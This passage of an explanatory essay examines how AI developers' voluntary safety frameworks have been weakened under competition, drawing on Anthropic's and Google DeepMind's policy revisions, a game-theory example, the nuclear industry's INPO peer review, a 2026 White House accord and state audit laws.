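Google DeepMind weakened its framework too. An earlier version named three internal councils with a role in its safety decisions, while the next referred only to an "appropriate governance function". A monitor checking whether the right people had approved a release would no longer know whom to ask.

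Neither company clearly justified these changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the rules had improved or merely become easier to satisfy. Companies need to revise safety rules as they learn more, and a company that publishes a vaguer document may still be stricter in private. A scheme could require members to publish their reasons for weakening a rule and wait, say, 90 days before the change takes effect, so that a company couldn't relax a rule in the same week that a new model failed it. The monitor should also keep dated copies of every version of the rules, because it has to judge each release against the promise that applied at the time.

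### Competition that punishes the careful

A company may keep a promise willingly until its rivals start to gain from ignoring theirs. Suppose two developers each earn $100 million if both spend three months on extra safety tests. If only one of them tests, it earns $60 million and its faster rival earns $130 million. If neither tests, each earns $80 million. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both tested than if neither did. An expected penalty of more than $30 million for skipping the tests would make testing more profitable.

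Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for severe risks. The original version, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training of stronger models if it could no longer keep up with its own safety requirements. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

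The reasoning has some force. If Anthropic paused and a less careful company took its place at the frontier, customers would use that company's models, and the world might be no safer. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, also points out that the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The previous version of the policy contained such a clause.

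Critics saw the change as a breach of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable, and that it had already altered some requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's own rules probably allowed the change, but its promise to pause lapsed while rivals were racing ahead, which is when such a promise matters most.

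The new policy changes what outsiders can check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports and on the selection, access and work of external reviewers. A monitor can check whether Anthropic publishes those reports and has them reviewed, but can no longer accuse the company of breaking a commitment to pause. Anthropic issued three further versions by 26 May, each with a marked-up comparison that makes changes in wording much easier to find.

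Some companies' standards depend on what their rivals do. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Meta's main threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similarly dangerous model elsewhere could keep Meta below the threshold. If each new model were allowed to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available, twelve releases at that limit would raise the level of risk by about 80% (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80) without any company taking a large step.

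Outside monitoring can help. In the example of the two developers, each might agree to test if it could be sure that the other was also testing. Neither will take the other's word for it, but both might trust an evaluator with access to both companies. Verification doesn't make skipping the tests less profitable, so the agreement still needs a penalty, or at least a credible threat that the other developer will stop testing too.

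### Peer review in the nuclear industry

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators created a much stronger voluntary body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company running a commercial nuclear plant joined. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant roughly every two years. INPO grades the plants and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives, but doesn't publish them.

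Two outside organisations give operators reason to heed INPO's opinion. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can fine an operator or shut its plant. Operators also have a financial interest in each other's safety, because US law requires them all to contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any plant.

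At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer review identified a management problem that the owner didn't correct until the regulator intervened. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987, the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers had failed, and the company's top executives soon left.

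US nuclear plants became much more reliable over the following decades. INPO may be partly responsible, but the regulator also became stricter and the industry gained experience, and there is no group of American plants without INPO for comparison. The contrast with Responsible Care therefore suggests that voluntary inspection works better when an insurer and a regulator back it, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

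An AI version of INPO would be harder to run because AI developers differ from nuclear operators. Nuclear operators in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to each other. A small model host can hide its operation or reopen under a new name, which a reactor owner can't do. The few companies that train frontier models resemble nuclear operators more closely, but they compete directly and can operate without an insurer's approval.

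### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest voluntary scheme for frontier developers resembles INPO in some ways but has no regulator or insurer to enforce it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

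1. Controls inside the company monitor models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. Desai warns that two companies could therefore hire auditors of very different quality and both claim to comply. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that governments will later make these measures law.

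After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the same date.

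Deadlines make the accord easier to monitor than the 2023 commitments. A journalist can ask each company in January for the name of its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The quality of the audit will be much harder to judge from outside. The promise about the board committee is weaker than the others, because a company that tried and failed to arrange the review in time could still say it had kept its word.

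The penalty for leaving a voluntary standard is uncertain. A company might lose the administration's goodwill, which could be valuable if it sells to the government or wants to avoid stricter laws. But that penalty depends on the preferences of the people in office, who could overlook a violation by a company they like.

### How strong is the case for voluntary schemes?

Supporters argue that voluntary schemes are quick to set up. The accord's external auditors are due about three months after the signing, while audits under Illinois's new law begin in 2028. That speed is an advantage if the auditors are competent and start promptly. However, 17 months after the first companies signed the 2023 commitments, outsiders could find adequate evidence for only about half of the indicators.

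Voluntary schemes can also draw on companies' knowledge of their own systems, which governments lack, and let companies try several approaches before a legislature imposes one on everybody. thezvi, though critical of Anthropic's new policy, credits the original with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and with contributing an idea that California and New York later put into law. This influence is probably the best argument for such schemes, even where the original promise didn't last.

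Companies don't reliably adopt good ideas without pressure. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where many companies had not copied established practices from other industries, such as risk committees and internal audits.

Another argument for voluntary standards is that a company can make one promise for the whole world, while a state has limited power over foreign companies. The Seoul commitments attracted signatories from several continents, including companies beyond the power of American law, but couldn't make them all keep their promises. Six signatories have no published framework, and all of them except Inflection AI are based outside the United States.

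Wang, Huang and colleagues add that companies under voluntary rules can concentrate on safety instead of on minimising their legal risk. Lawyers may advise a company to write down as little as possible if any sentence could lead to a fine. But when nobody checks, a company may use this freedom to do nothing. A sensible compromise would let companies choose and improve their methods but legally require them to let someone check the results.

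### What legal duties add

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law also sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws. Developers must publish a framework covering specified subjects, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, and update it every year.

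A legal duty solves several problems with voluntary promises. A developer covered by the law can't opt out after a bad audit. Its covered competitors must also pay for audits, so being careful puts it at less of a disadvantage. The developer can still rewrite its framework, but it can't remove a subject the law requires.

Compulsory audits also make inspection certain, which can reduce the penalty needed to deter violations. If an auditor detects half of the violations, the penalty needed to outweigh a $100,000 gain falls from $1 million to $200,000. If the auditor detects only a tenth of them, it remains $1 million.

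The law can't guarantee the audit's quality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The developer also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

Legal penalties can also be too small to deter violations. If a developer earned an extra $50 million by releasing a model before finishing a promised test, it would still keep $49 million after paying SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, even if California was certain to catch it and impose the full amount. The EU can impose fines based on a share of turnover, which are harder to treat as a business expense.

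Enforcing a company's own framework may also encourage it to promise less. Stelling and colleagues point out that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. A cautious legal department could replace "we will test every model" with "we may test models where appropriate", and an auditor would then have little to check. A law can prevent this by setting minimum requirements for what a framework says about each subject, as well as which subjects it covers.

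The Illinois duty also doesn't cover companies that only host other developers' models, so the twelve hosts could serve the open-weight assistant for years without an audit under SB 315. A customer or marketplace that wanted an audit of rules such as serving the named model would still have to require it by contract and be willing to stop doing business with a host that refused.
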